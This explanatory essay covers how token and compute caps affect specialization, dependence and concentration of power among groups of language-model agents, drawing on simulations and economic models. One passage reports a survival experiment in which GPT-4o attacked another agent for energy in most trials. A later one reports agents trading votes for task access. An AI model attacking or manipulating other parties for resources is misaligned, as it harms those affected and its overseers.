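# How resource limits shape the division of labor and power among AI agents

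## What are resource caps among AI agents, and why might they matter for power?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions over many steps. Most current agents are large language models connected to tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Developers often run agents in groups. One agent may plan while others search, write or check, and they exchange messages in ordinary language. Every step uses computation, which providers usually measure and price in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

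A resource cap is an enforced limit on an agent's tokens, computing time, messages, memory or tasks. Caps exist mainly to control cost, but they may also affect how a group of agents organizes itself. An agent that cannot read everything has to rely on another agent to choose what it reads, and one that has run out of tokens can do nothing until someone supplies more. If many agents come to rely on the same one, that agent may gain power, meaning the ability to change what other agents can do or get. The group's overseers, the people or institutions responsible for watching it and stepping in, would then need to know which agent that is.

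### What agents consume

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts tokens by their role. Input tokens carry the user's request, reasoning tokens hold the model's intermediate work, external tokens come back from searches and other tools, and output tokens reach the user. A group of agents also uses communication tokens, which pass between its members. Token consumption grows fast because agents loop through reasoning, tool use and correction. Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens a week in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026.

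*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes what can happen without a cap. In late 2025, an engineering team deployed four research agents, and two of them got stuck in a loop, asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days before anyone noticed and cost $47,000.

By mid-2026, large companies were limiting AI use. According to *From "Token Race" to "Token Restraint"* (Zhang Yaqi, 2026), a report in Chinese, Uber had spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding by April and then capped each employee at $1,500 a month per tool. Walmart capped the use of its in-house agents. Meta and AT&T also put limits on staff, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). The heaviest-spending firms pay around $7,500 per employee per month, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). Most of these caps apply to employees and affect agents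 only through the people who run them. They are good evidence that token budgets are scarce in practice, but they don't show how scarcity changes relations among agents.

A resource cap has to be enforced from outside the model, because a model may not keep to a budget written into its prompt. Ye and Tan cite experiments in which models often overran the budget in their instructions when it was tight. Of the eight agent frameworks they compare, seven have built-in token limits and the eighth has partial ones. An enforced cap is binding when it is low enough to change what the agent does, so a limit of 100,000 tokens is not binding for an agent that needs 20,000.

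### Five kinds of cap

When a team of agents shares one budget, whatever one agent uses is unavailable to the rest. In Ye and Tan's account of delegation, an agent may give parts of its budget to sub-agents, but those parts may not add up to more than the original budget. Somebody has to divide the shared budget, and the rule for dividing it may matter as much as its size.

A fixed quota gives each agent its own limit, whatever the others do. Ye and Tan's example contract allows an agent 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and ten rounds of work, and it ends as soon as any one of these runs out. A quota can also apply to effort. In the simulation in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), every agent must divide exactly one unit of labor among tasks in each round, so agents can differ only in how they divide their labor.

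Other agents live on a balance that they must earn back. Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, put five agents into a simulation of up to 30 days in which generating tokens costs energy. A correct answer to an exam question earns 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on its difficulty. An agent that reaches zero stops until another agent donates to it. The price of a model call is

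cost = 0.015 × tokens × √(model size),

with size in billions of parameters, so that 1,000 tokens cost a model of size 4 30 units and a model of size 9 45 units. When the instructions told each agent to maximize its own energy, the two larger models ran out in every run and the three smaller ones never did. Hansen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the same token price for everyone, and no agent ran out. This comes close to isolating the effect of the price difference, but there is a catch. Taking model size out of the formula also made tokens cheaper for all five agents, by half for the smallest and by two thirds for the largest. General cheapness may therefore explain the survival of the larger models as well as equal treatment does.

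A limit on reading or messages leaves an agent free to compute but restricts what it can learn from others. In the experiment in *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026), each agent may read one message and may give that right to another agent. An agent that collects enough of these rights can read everything and becomes a hub, through which most of the group's information passes. If the experimenters also cap how many rights one agent may hold, no single hub can form, and the group has to build relays, agents that gather messages from a few others and pass them on. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) instead sets delivery budgets of 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens and withholds any message that is too long. The agents have a separate 4,096 tokens for reasoning, so an agent can reason at some length and still be unable to pass on much of the result.

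Finally, there may be too few rewarded tasks for all the agents. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) ran 25-day simulations with six identical agents and only three tasks a day, all cybersecurity puzzles. Each agent starts with 38 units of energy, loses 3 a day and uses another 0.08 for every model call. The tasks yield 14, 22 and 34 units, and only a verified solution creates new energy. An agent that never gets a task or a gift runs out of energy in less than two weeks.

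Zhang and Shang's worlds combine limited task access with a balance that agents must earn back, and other experiments also mix several kinds of cap. A pattern in these experiments cannot be attributed to any one cap unless the experimenters changed only that cap.

### Three kinds of compute inequality

One agent can have an advantage over another because it runs on a better model, has more tokens for the same model, or has more copies of itself. A better model may succeed at tasks where a weaker one fails however many tokens it uses. More tokens allow longer reasoning, more attempts and more messages. Copies can work on different things at the same time, and they may also give the agent more votes if the group makes decisions by voting.

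These advantages can partly replace one another. He, Chen and colleagues point out that a small model with long chains of reasoning can match a large model that answers immediately. He, Cai and colleagues convert tokens into copies of an agent. If a group uses *k* tokens on a task and a single agent uses *c* on average, the group's budget is equivalent to *k*/*c* independent agents. A team that uses 60,000 tokens where a single agent needs 10,000 must therefore do better than six agents working separately to show that communication helped.

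The value of extra copies falls quickly. If each copy solves a problem with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* copies is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.3, this gives 0.30 for one copy, 0.66 for three and 0.88 for six. Real copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the gain, and someone still has to pick out the right answer. If the solution needs a fact that none of the copies has, *p* is close to zero and more copies hardly help, so access to information can be worth more than compute.

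The Energy Society shows how hard it is to separate the effects of the model, the amount it writes and the energy charge per token on an agent's position. Its agents run on five different models, and the two largest used the most energy even when the charge per token was the same for all, because they wrote more tokens.

### Early computational markets and Sugarscape

Researchers studied scarce resources among programs long before language models. In *The Behavior of Computational Ecologies*, Huberman and Hogg (1988) treated networks of interacting programs as ecologies. Huberman explains in *The Ecology of Computation* that they did so because growing computer networks seldom had a central authority to schedule work and allocate resources. Programs had to make local decisions with partial and delayed information. Later studies of such systems found large oscillations and even chaotic behavior.

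In the same year, Miller and Drexler proposed "agoric" systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, in *Markets and Computation*. Each piece of software pays for the storage and processor time it uses, passes the cost on to whoever it serves, and may add a fee. Their companion chapter, *Incentive Engineering* (1988), recast processor scheduling as an auction. Miller and Drexler also noted that, unlike human specialists, specialized programs can be copied almost instantly, which limits their power to charge high prices. A human specialist can charge a high price as long as training a rival takes years, but a software specialist lacks that protection unless a cap on compute prevents others from running a copy.

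*Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) turned the idea into a working system in which programs bid for idle time on a network of workstations. The highest bidder won each time slice and paid the second-highest bid. Administrators negotiated each user's funding, and some users could earn more by selling time on their own machines. In a simulation with 64 machines, three programs with funding in the ratio 3:2:1 got processor time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1. With 36 machines and funding of 10:5:1, the ratio was 12.11:4.68:1, and the richest program got 68 percent of the time with 62.5 percent of the money. The market mostly reproduced the inequality in funding that administrators had set, and slightly increased it in the second case.

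Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's Sugarscape model, which Runestone Academy's *Sugarscape* dates to 1996, produced inequality from a much simpler rule. Agents on a grid move to the richest site they can see and eat the sugar there. They differ in eyesight and in how much sugar they need, and they die if they cannot find enough. Epstein told MIT Technology Review in *Artificial Societies* (1997) that skewed wealth appeared in run after run and under many variations of the rules. In a Modeling Commons version, *Sugarscape 3 Wealth Distribution*, only a minority of agents end up with above-average wealth. The model does not isolate the effect of scarcity, because the agents differ from birth and some parts of the grid are richer than others.

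Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, rebuilt the Sugarscape simulation with language models as agents. In one test, they placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food on the grid. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 percent of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 percent. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o attacked in 17 percent. The figures are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few trials, and the models are now old. Still, the same limit led to opposite behavior in different models, so a theory of resource caps probably won't predict much unless it accounts for the agents' dispositions.

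### The Gini coefficient

These experiments usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all agents hold the same amount, towards 1, when one agent holds everything. It is calculated from the Lorenz curve, which, as NetLogo's documentation explains, plots the share of total wealth held by the poorest x% of agents as x increases. The curve is a straight diagonal if all agents hold the same amount and falls below that diagonal if they don't. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal.

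For a list of holdings *x*₁ to *x*ₙ in rising order, *The Emergence of Inequality*, a tutorial on Sugarscape, uses the formula

G = 2(1·*x*₁ + 2·*x*₂ + … + *n*·*x*ₙ) / (*n* × total) − (*n* + 1)/*n*.

If four agents have shares of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the sum in parentheses is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 2.8 = 3.4. Doubling that and dividing by 4 gives 1.7, and subtracting 5/4 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.45.

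With four agents, the formula gives at most 0.75, when one agent holds everything. A value of 0.45 is therefore higher in the possible range than it looks. Quite different groups can also have the same value. Shares of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 give 0.45 too, though here the top two agents hold nearly equal shares. Other measures of concentration can distinguish these cases.

Measured inequality also depends on what one counts. Zhang and Shang average two Gini coefficients, one for the tasks each agent has received and one for the energy it holds. They include agents that have run out of energy, counting their energy as zero. Excluding these agents could make a world seem more equal simply because its poorest members had gone.

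### Specialization, brokerage, dependence and concentrated power

A resource cap might lead to concentrated power through specialization, brokerage, and dependence. Under a cap, agents may specialize, which means that an agent spends a larger share of its effort on one kind of task than the group does on average. Specialists then need each other's results, and some agent may become a broker, connecting others who have no other good route to each other. The others may come to depend on the broker. If enough of them depend on the same agent, power is concentrated. This sequence is plausible, but any step may fail to lead to the next.

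Agents can specialize without a broker. In one of the designs that He, Cai and colleagues tested, three agents split a set of documents among themselves and a fourth acts as a hub, combining their findings. If the three readers had sent their findings to each other instead, they would have divided the reading the same way without a hub.

An agent depends on another to the extent that it would be worse off, given its alternatives, if the other stopped dealing with it. Being central therefore doesn't make others dependent on an agent if any other agent could take its place. But a central agent may still have influence, and can mislead a group that could manage without it. In the simulated network of *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), false statements that began with central agents spread faster and reached more of the network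 than those that began at the edge, which often didn't spread beyond it.

Dependence may be mutual or spread over several agents. In the Energy Society, when agents were instructed to maximize the group's total energy, the two larger models ran out of energy in every run and needed donations to start again. Four of the five agents made donations, so the larger models did not depend on a single donor. Some donors gave so much that they ran out themselves.

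Agents can also keep competing for power after this kind of dependence ends. In four of their worlds, Zhang and Shang made energy symbolic, so agents could still see and transfer it, but running out no longer stopped them. Transfers fell from 41 in the matched worlds to 1, and gifts that kept another agent going fell from 12 to none. The elected agent still had allocation authority, the enforced right to decide who gets the scarce tasks. Agents made 36 promises of access to tasks, traded votes for access five times and contested 89 elections.

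## When does a limit on resources make it worthwhile to specialize?

A resource cap makes specialization worthwhile if agents get more done with the same resources by dividing the work than by each doing all of it. They might for at least four reasons. One agent may be relatively better at some tasks than another. Concentrating on a few tasks may make an agent more productive. A shared tool may not let two agents do the same thing at once. And an expert's time may be too scarce to spend on easy problems. These reasons lead to different predictions about what happens when a cap tightens.

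### Comparative advantage under a token cap

Suppose two agents repair software. Each repair takes one search to find the faulty code and one fix. Each agent has 12,000 tokens. Agent A uses 1,000 tokens for a search and 1,000 for a fix, while agent B uses 2,000 for a search and 6,000 for a fix. Only completed repairs count as output.

| Arrangement | A's searches | A's fixes | B's searches | B's fixes | Pairs |
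|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent works alone | 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| B only searches | 3 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 9 |

Specialization yields 20 percent more from the same tokens, even though A is better than B at both tasks. The gain arises because each search uses tokens that could have gone to fixes, and A gives up a whole fix per search while B gives up only a third of one. B therefore has a comparative advantage in searching, meaning that it gives up less of the other task. David Ricardo used this reasoning in 1817 to explain trade between countries.

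The gain would disappear if B were at the same disadvantage to A on both tasks. If B needed 2,000 tokens for a fix, it would need twice as many tokens as A for each task, and the two agents would make nine pairs with or without specialization. Copies of the same model with the same tools and information have no comparative advantage over one another.

Dividing the work also uses tokens, because A has to tell B what to look for and then read what B found. Every 1,000 tokens A spends on this coordination reduces output by half a pair, so the gain of 1.5 pairs is gone once A spends 3,000 tokens, a quarter of its budget. If B could do the coordinating instead, it could spend 6,000 tokens before the gain was gone, because each of B's tokens produces half as much as one of A's.

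The gain also depends on demand. If users want only four pairs, A can make them all for 8,000 tokens, and neither agent reaches its cap. Handing the searches to B would raise total use to 12,000 tokens without producing more pairs. A's cap makes B's help necessary only when demand exceeds six pairs. Between six and 7.5 pairs, the two agents can still meet demand without specializing, but specializing uses fewer tokens.

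All this assumes that every agent's tokens cost the same. If B's tokens cost less than half as much as A's, having B do the searches is cheaper even when no cap binds, so a large price difference can encourage the same division of labor as a cap.

### Coordination costs and team size

Comparative advantage requires agents that differ from the start. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, explain why even identical workers would specialize. In their model, making a product takes a large number of tasks, and none of them can be left out. A team of *n* workers splits the tasks equally, so each worker has *n* times as long for each task as someone who does everything. Workers spend part of that time learning the task, which makes the rest of their time on it more productive. Output per worker therefore rises with the size of the team, but so does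 the cost of coordinating it. Net output per worker is

y = A·Hᵞ·nᶿ − λ·nᵝ

where *H* is general knowledge, *A* is the level of technology and λ is the level of coordination costs. The exponents γ, θ and β set how fast output rises with knowledge, how fast it rises with specialization, and how fast coordination costs rise with team size. If β is larger than θ, costs eventually overtake gains, and the best team size is the one at which an additional member adds as much to costs as to output:

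n* = (θ·A·Hᵞ / (β·λ))^(1/(β − θ))

For example, suppose A·Hᵞ is 10, θ is 0.5, and λ and β are both 1. Net output per worker is then 10√n − n. A worker alone produces 9. Output per worker peaks at 25 in a team of 25, and falls to zero in a team of 100, where coordination uses up everything. If coordination used twice as much output at every team size, the best size would fall to about six.

Adam Smith thought the size of the market limits specialization. Becker and Murphy argue that coordination costs usually stop it sooner. A large city has many pediatricians with nearly the same skills, although each could learn more by treating a single disease. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to visit several such specialists. Coordination costs also include shirking, misleading messages and attempts by one specialist to extract more from the others. Becker and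 Murphy support their case with examples rather than measurements, and they concede that market size could explain many of them.

The argument applies less obviously to language models, which usually don't change during a task, than to surgeons, who improve with every operation. But an agent that has read part of a program can make a second change there without reading it again. Suppose that four agents have to work on four parts of a program, and that reading one part takes 5,000 tokens. Reading takes 80,000 tokens in total if every agent works on every part, but only 20,000 if each agent keeps to one part. Reading then plays the role that learning has in Becker and Murphy's model, and identical agents have a reason to specialize.

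### Tasks that agents cannot do at the same time

Identical agents may also specialize to stay out of each other's way. Two cooks who share one pot gain little if each tries to make whole soups, because one of them must wait while the other cooks. With two pots, they can work side by side. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, turn this idea into a heuristic. Let *f(i)* be the share of total working time that subtask *i* takes, and *Bᵢ* the number of agents that can do it at once. Adding an *N*th agent speeds up that subtask by a factor of

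s(N, Bᵢ) = min(N, Bᵢ) / min(N − 1, Bᵢ)

and speeds up the whole task by

S = 1 / Σ (f(i) / s(N, Bᵢ)).

For two agents, *s* is 2 if both can do the subtask at once and 1 if they can't. If half the work needs the only pot, S = 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/2) = 1.33. With a second pot, S = 2. The formula adapts Amdahl's law, a 1967 rule for how much extra processors speed up a computation. When *S* is low, a second generalist adds little, and the agents should take complementary subtasks. When *S* is high, generalists do better because they don't have to wait for each other. The heuristic doesn't calculate how fast specialists would be, so it predicts only that specialization becomes rarer as *S* rises.

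Mieczkowski and colleagues tested this in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two agents deliver soups. The agents learned by trial and error, rather than being language models, and both received the same reward. The researchers measured specialization with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each agent performed each kind of action. It is 0 if the two agents have the same mix of actions and 1 if their actions don't overlap.

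The first experiment covered 3,200 kitchens, which differed in layout, equipment and recipe. About three quarters of the teams scored at least 0.5 and so counted as specialized. The average score was 0.77 with one pot and 0.57 with two. The correlation between *S* and specialization was −0.49, in the predicted direction. A classifier based on *S* sorted teams into specialists and generalists with 74 percent accuracy, but calling every team specialized would have been about as accurate. Agents also specialized more in larger kitchens, regardless of the bottlenecks.

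In the second experiment, the researchers therefore made all kitchens the same size and kept the distances between workstations comparable. Average specialization was 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two. The correlation strengthened to −0.67 and the accuracy rose to 91 percent, although only 58 percent of the teams were specialized. This experiment comes close to isolating the effect of a limit, because the researchers changed the number of pots while holding most other things constant. However, it limited access to a shared tool, and a cap on each agent's tokens may work differently.

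The third experiment used kitchens of seven sizes that all had the same best strategy, which for soup with three onions was for both agents to do everything. Average specialization was 0.31 in the smallest kitchen and 0.75 in the largest, while average reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7. The agents specialized because they had failed to learn the better strategy. When the researchers sealed off the added floor space, leaving no more to explore, rewards still tended to fall with kitchen size, but specialization showed no trend. The fact that a group of agents specialized is therefore weak evidence that specializing was worthwhile.

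Working in parallel saves time but not tokens. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five identical language-model agents 20 programming subtasks. According to Amdahl's law, five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one if 90 percent of the work can run in parallel, and 1.2 times as fast if only 20 percent can. As the law predicts, teams gained the most speed on highly parallel tasks and almost none on highly serial ones. On the serial tasks, teams with assigned subtasks used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and were only 1.13 times as fast. Under a shared token cap, such a team would run out of tokens long before a single agent did.

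In the same experiment, teams did worse when agents divided the work themselves. The median speedup was 1.36 with assigned subtasks but 0.88 when agents chose their own, so the typical team that chose its own subtasks was slower than one agent. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19, partly because agents overwrote each other's files. The one advantage of free choice was that agents spent less time waiting for the slowest member of the team. The 2025 heuristic leaves out coordination overhead and assumes equally able agents, so it can't account for these losses or for gains from combining strong and weak models.

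### Keeping the expert for hard problems

*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) shows that a hierarchy is a natural way to organize knowledge when nobody knows in advance who can solve a problem. Production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists. That way, workers don't have to learn things they will rarely use or take up the specialists' time with routine work.

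If one question takes a share *h* of the expert's period, and workers pass up a share *q* of their problems, an expert can serve

n = 1/(h × q)

workers who each meet one problem per period. With *h* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.25, the expert can answer ten questions, and 40 workers pass up exactly ten. The workers solve the other 30 problems themselves. If the expert stopped answering questions and worked through a problem from start to finish, it would solve only one in the same time. The hierarchy is worthwhile as long as answering a question takes the expert much less time than solving a whole problem and the workers can handle most problems on their own.

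*Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, surveys later work on such hierarchies and reports that early empirical studies of human organizations have confirmed many of the main implications. But software specialists are easy to copy, as Miller and Drexler noted, so an AI expert is scarce only if its tokens are expensive or somebody limits them.

### Coding teams with a lead and workers

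The closest equivalent among language models to Garicano's hierarchy is a cascade, in which a cheap model tries first and an expensive one takes over if the answer looks unreliable. *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) reverses this order. An expensive model, GPT-6.1 Sol, leads every task, decides what to change and produces the final answer. It hands easy subtasks, such as searching code, reading files and running tests, to a small model on the user's own hardware.

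On 50 long coding tasks, the expensive model solved 29 with or without the helper, but with the helper its cost fell from $2.11 to $0.70 per task. Paying a commercial price for the helper would have brought the total to only $0.81. With a much smaller helper, of 2 billion parameters, the team solved 30 tasks at $0.71 per task. On its own, this smaller helper solved none of the 30 tasks that Gu and Lin gave it. Garicano's arrangement, a cascade, would therefore have saved nothing, because the helper would have had to pass every task to the expensive model. As a helper, it could do the searching and reading, where its disadvantage was smallest, which is close to what comparative advantage predicts.

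Only part of the saving came from using a cheaper model. Even without a helper, the expensive model started copies of itself on 98 percent of the tasks. A short instruction to delegate work that needed many tool calls, and to use few tools itself, cut its cost to 60 percent even when the copies did the delegated work. Replacing the copies with a small model lowered the cost to about a third. Without the instruction, the team with the smallest helper solved only 22 tasks. The saving also depended on task length. When the expensive model needed fewer than 25 calls by itself, delegation cut the cost to about 60 percent, though it raised the cost on 11 percent of these tasks. When the model needed more than 200 calls, delegation cut the cost to about a quarter. Short tasks seem to leave too little work to spread the cost of coordination over.

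*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) separates planning from execution more strictly. A manager reads a bug report, sends workers to explore the code, writes a plan and reviews the result, but it can't open any files. The workers send back summaries because the manager could not read all the files they open. On 200 real software problems, a strong manager with weak workers solved 62 percent, compared with 60 percent for the strong model alone and 51 percent for the weak model alone. Liu estimates that the team needed about 6,600 strong-model tokens and 60,000 weak-model tokens per problem, while the strong model alone needed about 30,000. At these figures, the team is cheaper if a weak-model token costs less than about 39 percent of a strong-model token.

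Adding a manager helps only if the manager is good at managing, though. When Liu put the weak model in both roles, the team solved 42 percent of a 50-problem subset, compared with 44 percent for the weak model alone. That difference is one problem, too small to show clear harm, but the structure brought no benefit and used about 75,000 tokens per problem instead of 15,000. Liu also tried a simpler arrangement in which the worker made its own attempt and the strong manager only reviewed it. This solved 53 percent, which suggests that most of the manager's value came before the worker started writing code. Delegation may need a cap, since one manager in an early run created 317 exploration tasks for a single problem and crashed the system.

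*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza et al., 2026) studies which work a lead agent should delegate. The agents received a working program and its documentation, but not its code, and had to write a program that behaved the same way. They ran on three models from one family: Sol (the strongest), Terra, and Luna (much cheaper than Sol). All-Sol teams scored higher than a single Sol agent but cost three to seven times as much. The single agent did not get an equally large budget, so part of the gain may have come from extra compute rather than from the division of labor.

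Planning was the best use of workers. A Sol lead that delegated only exploration and planning, then wrote and tested the code itself, scored as high as one that delegated every stage, at half the cost. Using cheap Luna workers as planners achieved 47.5 percent of the gain from an all-Sol team for 13.9 percent of the added cost. But when Luna workers wrote the code, the team scored lower than a single Sol agent. A Terra lead with Luna workers scored 10.3 percent below a single Sol agent, so cheap workers didn't make up for a weak lead.

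The best number of workers depended on what they did. Two Luna planners raised the score 3.2 percent above that of a single Sol agent, and sixteen raised it 7.1 percent. Using more than four workers to write or test code did not raise the score further. More writers split the code into more files, which the lead then had to put together. In Becker and Murphy's terms, coordination costs offset the gains at about four writers but had not yet done so at sixteen planners. The result also fits Mieczkowski and colleagues' heuristic, because many agents can probe a program at the same time. Planning did not have the same advantage on a set of 16 libraries for which the agents received a code skeleton. The skeleton already supplied most of the plan, and workers were most useful for writing code.

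These three coding experiments show which division of labor gives good results for the money. None of them lowered a token cap step by step, so they don't show how a team would reorganize if its budget shrank.

### What happens when a cap tightens

In the example with A and B, halving both token budgets to 6,000 leaves the gain from specialization at 20 percent if coordination uses no tokens. If A must spend 2,000 tokens on coordination however much the agents produce, the result depends on the budget. Specialization then yields 8 pairs instead of 7.5 with the original budgets, but 3.5 instead of 3.75 with the smaller ones. The two arrangements produce the same amount at 8,000 tokens per agent. If users want only ten pairs, agents with 16,000 tokens each can supply them without specializing, so specialization raises output only when budgets are between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Cutting budgets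 from 20,000 to 12,000 therefore makes specialization worthwhile, but it stops being worthwhile if they are cut again to 6,000.

Becker and Murphy's model has no such middle range. Workers always use all their time, so the cap always binds, and output on a task rises more than proportionally with the time a worker spends on it. If coordination costs stay the same, a tighter cap always means less specialization. In the numerical example, halving workers' time reduces the first term from 10√n to about 3.5√n and the best team size from 25 to about three. If coordination costs fell in the same proportion as output, the best team size would not change.

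In the heuristic of Mieczkowski and colleagues, halving the token budgets doesn't change *S*, because *S* depends only on how many agents can do each subtask at once. But if a limit on access means that a team of coding agents can run only one test at a time instead of two, *S* falls, and having one agent do the testing becomes more attractive.

In Garicano's hierarchy, it matters whose budget shrinks. An expert with half the time can answer five questions instead of ten and serve 20 workers instead of 40. For the expert to keep all 40, the workers would have to learn enough to pass up only one problem in eight. If the workers' budgets shrink instead, they may give up sooner. If they pass up half their problems, the expert can serve only 20 workers, even though its budget is unchanged.

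The theories also differ on how better AI models affect specialization. In Becker and Murphy's model, more general knowledge makes specialization more productive. Doubling the first term in the example raises the best team size from 25 to 100. Comparative advantage depends only on the agents' relative costs, so an improvement that makes weak models nearly as good as strong ones at everything removes the gain from specializing. The coding experiments can't show which theory is right, because putting stronger models in the same team also changes the cost, the quality of the plans and the amount of work that needs delegating.

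Liu's token counts show that a cap can favor either specialization or a single agent on the same task, depending on which tokens it covers. With a limit of 10,000 strong-model tokens per problem, a typical run by the manager and its workers would fit, but the strong model working alone would run out a third of the way through. With a limit of 40,000 tokens of any kind, the strong model alone would finish, but the team would run out.

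## Do AI agents divide the work without being told to?

Agents may fail to divide the work even when doing so would help. If they do divide it, a resource cap may not be the reason. They may learn from rewards that specializing works better, they may follow a role that a developer wrote into their instructions, or the rules of a simulation may favor specialists regardless of what the agents are like. Only an experiment that varies the cap can separate its effect from these other causes.

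### Specialization through trial and error

Some of the early evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents start with no strategy and repeat whatever earns rewards. Gasparrini, Solé and Sánchez-Fibla (2020), in *Individual Specialization in Multi-Task Environments with Multiagent Reinforcement Learners*, describe experiments they first presented in 2019. Agents on a small grid carried items from one area to a second (task 1) and from there to a third (task 2), and earned a reward for each delivery. If an agent does task 1 *t*₁ times and task 2 *t*₂ times, its specialization is

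S = |*t*₁ − *t*₂| / (*t*₁ + *t*₂).

An agent that makes 500 deliveries of each kind scores 0 for specialization, and one that makes 900 of one kind and 100 of the other scores 0.8. Two agents on an 8-by-8 grid shared both tasks about equally, while six agents on the same size grid specialized more. Nobody assigned the tasks, and each agent learned separately, so the agents learned to specialize without being told to. Six agents also crowd a small grid more than two do, so they may have specialized partly to stay out of each other's way.

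Gasparrini and colleagues also limited how many items could lie in the middle area, which capped how many times agents could do task 1 before somebody did task 2. They tried stricter and looser limits. The limit seemed to affect fairness and the stability of learning, and simulations with a stricter limit had more trouble settling on a strategy. They expected the limit to be linked to specialization too, but left that question for later work.

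Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, trained groups of four and ten agents to gather materials, trade them and build houses, while an AI planner learned to set their taxes. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the agents specialized by skill into gatherers and builders. They had unequal skills from the start, and a more skilled agent earned more for the same work, so comparative advantage may be enough to explain the specialization. According to *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), one shared neural network controlled all the agents. No agent could therefore learn a job that the others didn't know, but the network learned to act differently depending on an agent's situation.

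The agents also had no fixed labor budget. Labor reduced their reward, but they could work as much as they found worthwhile. The tax schedules that Zheng and colleagues compared changed how much an agent gained from working, but not how much it was allowed to work.

### Roles in Minecraft societies

Language-model agents can take on roles without any training during the simulation. *Project Sid* (Altera.AL, 2024) placed them in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, make tools and build. Societies of 30 agents developed lasting roles, but not when the researchers removed the modules that agents use to interpret each other's feelings and intentions. This is good evidence that the agents' design mattered, but the researchers did not vary how scarce resources were.

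Different output alone would have been weaker evidence of a division of labor. In another test, Altera.AL told 25 agents to explore and gather items, but placed them too far apart to meet, so they could not divide the work. After half an hour, some had found fewer than five kinds of item and others 30 to 40, mainly because they had started in different places.

### Eighteen agents and three goods

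Ji, Chen and colleagues report the most detailed of these simulations in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, from June 2026. The simulation has 18 agents, in two clans of six and a group of six without family ties, and runs for 30 rounds. In each round, a program sorts the agents into communities by how close they consider each other. Members of each community make speeches and propose how to divide the work. Each agent then decides for itself how to split its one unit of labor among three goods. The community pools what its members produce and shares out each good according to their tastes.

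The agents need all three goods together. An agent's benefit in a round depends on the good it is shortest of, relative to its tastes:

*u* = min(*R*₁/*p*₁, *R*₂/*p*₂, *R*₃/*p*₃)

where *R* is the amount of a good that the agent holds and *p* is its taste for that good. If its tastes are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and it holds 5, 3 and 1 units, the ratios are 10, 10 and 5. Its benefit is therefore 5, and more of the first two goods would not raise it.

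Agents also get better with practice. An agent with skill *s* that spends a share *l* of its labor on a good produces *l* × log(1 + *s*) units, and its skill in that good then rises by *l*. In the symmetric version of the simulation, every agent starts with a skill of 2 in each good. By round 30, an agent that has always made the same good produces about 37 percent more than one that has always split its labor equally. A specialist on its own would gain nothing from this, because it would lack the other two goods, but three specialists in a community that pools its output can supply each other. The rules therefore reward a division of labor without specifying who makes what.

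In the complementary version, each group starts with a skill of 4 in a different good and 1 in the other two, which gives it a comparative advantage in that good. Average benefits over the whole run were 7 to 11 percent higher than in the symmetric version, depending on the group.

### Does the lock-in score measure specialization?

The main evidence for specialization is a "lock-in" score, which rose to 0.972 with symmetric skills and, more quickly, to 0.985 with complementary ones. Ji and colleagues conclude that a stable division of labor emerged without central coordination. However, they define the score in two ways, one comparing an agent's skills with how it divides its labor and the other comparing its skills with its tastes. Both use cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common.

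A high score doesn't establish specialization under either definition. If the score compares labor with skills, a perfect generalist, which has equal skills and divides its labor equally, scores exactly 1. An agent that has made only one good scores almost the same in the last round, 0.996.

Suppose the score compares tastes with skills. An agent with tastes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 that divides its labor in the same proportions has skills of 17, 11 and 8 after 30 rounds, and scores 0.998. This agent makes everything it wants in roughly the amounts it wants, which is self-sufficiency rather than a division of labor. An agent that lives off its own output could move towards this pattern simply because it needs all three goods.

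Ji and colleagues also take the fact that the lock-in score stopped changing as a sign of stable roles. But under the definition based on tastes, the score would slow down in any case, because tastes are fixed and skills accumulate. An agent's three skills add up to 35 before the last round, so one more unit of practice barely changes their proportions. Ji and colleagues define a more direct measure, a Gini coefficient of how unequally each agent divides its labor over the last fifth of the rounds, but they base their case for specialization on the lock-in score.

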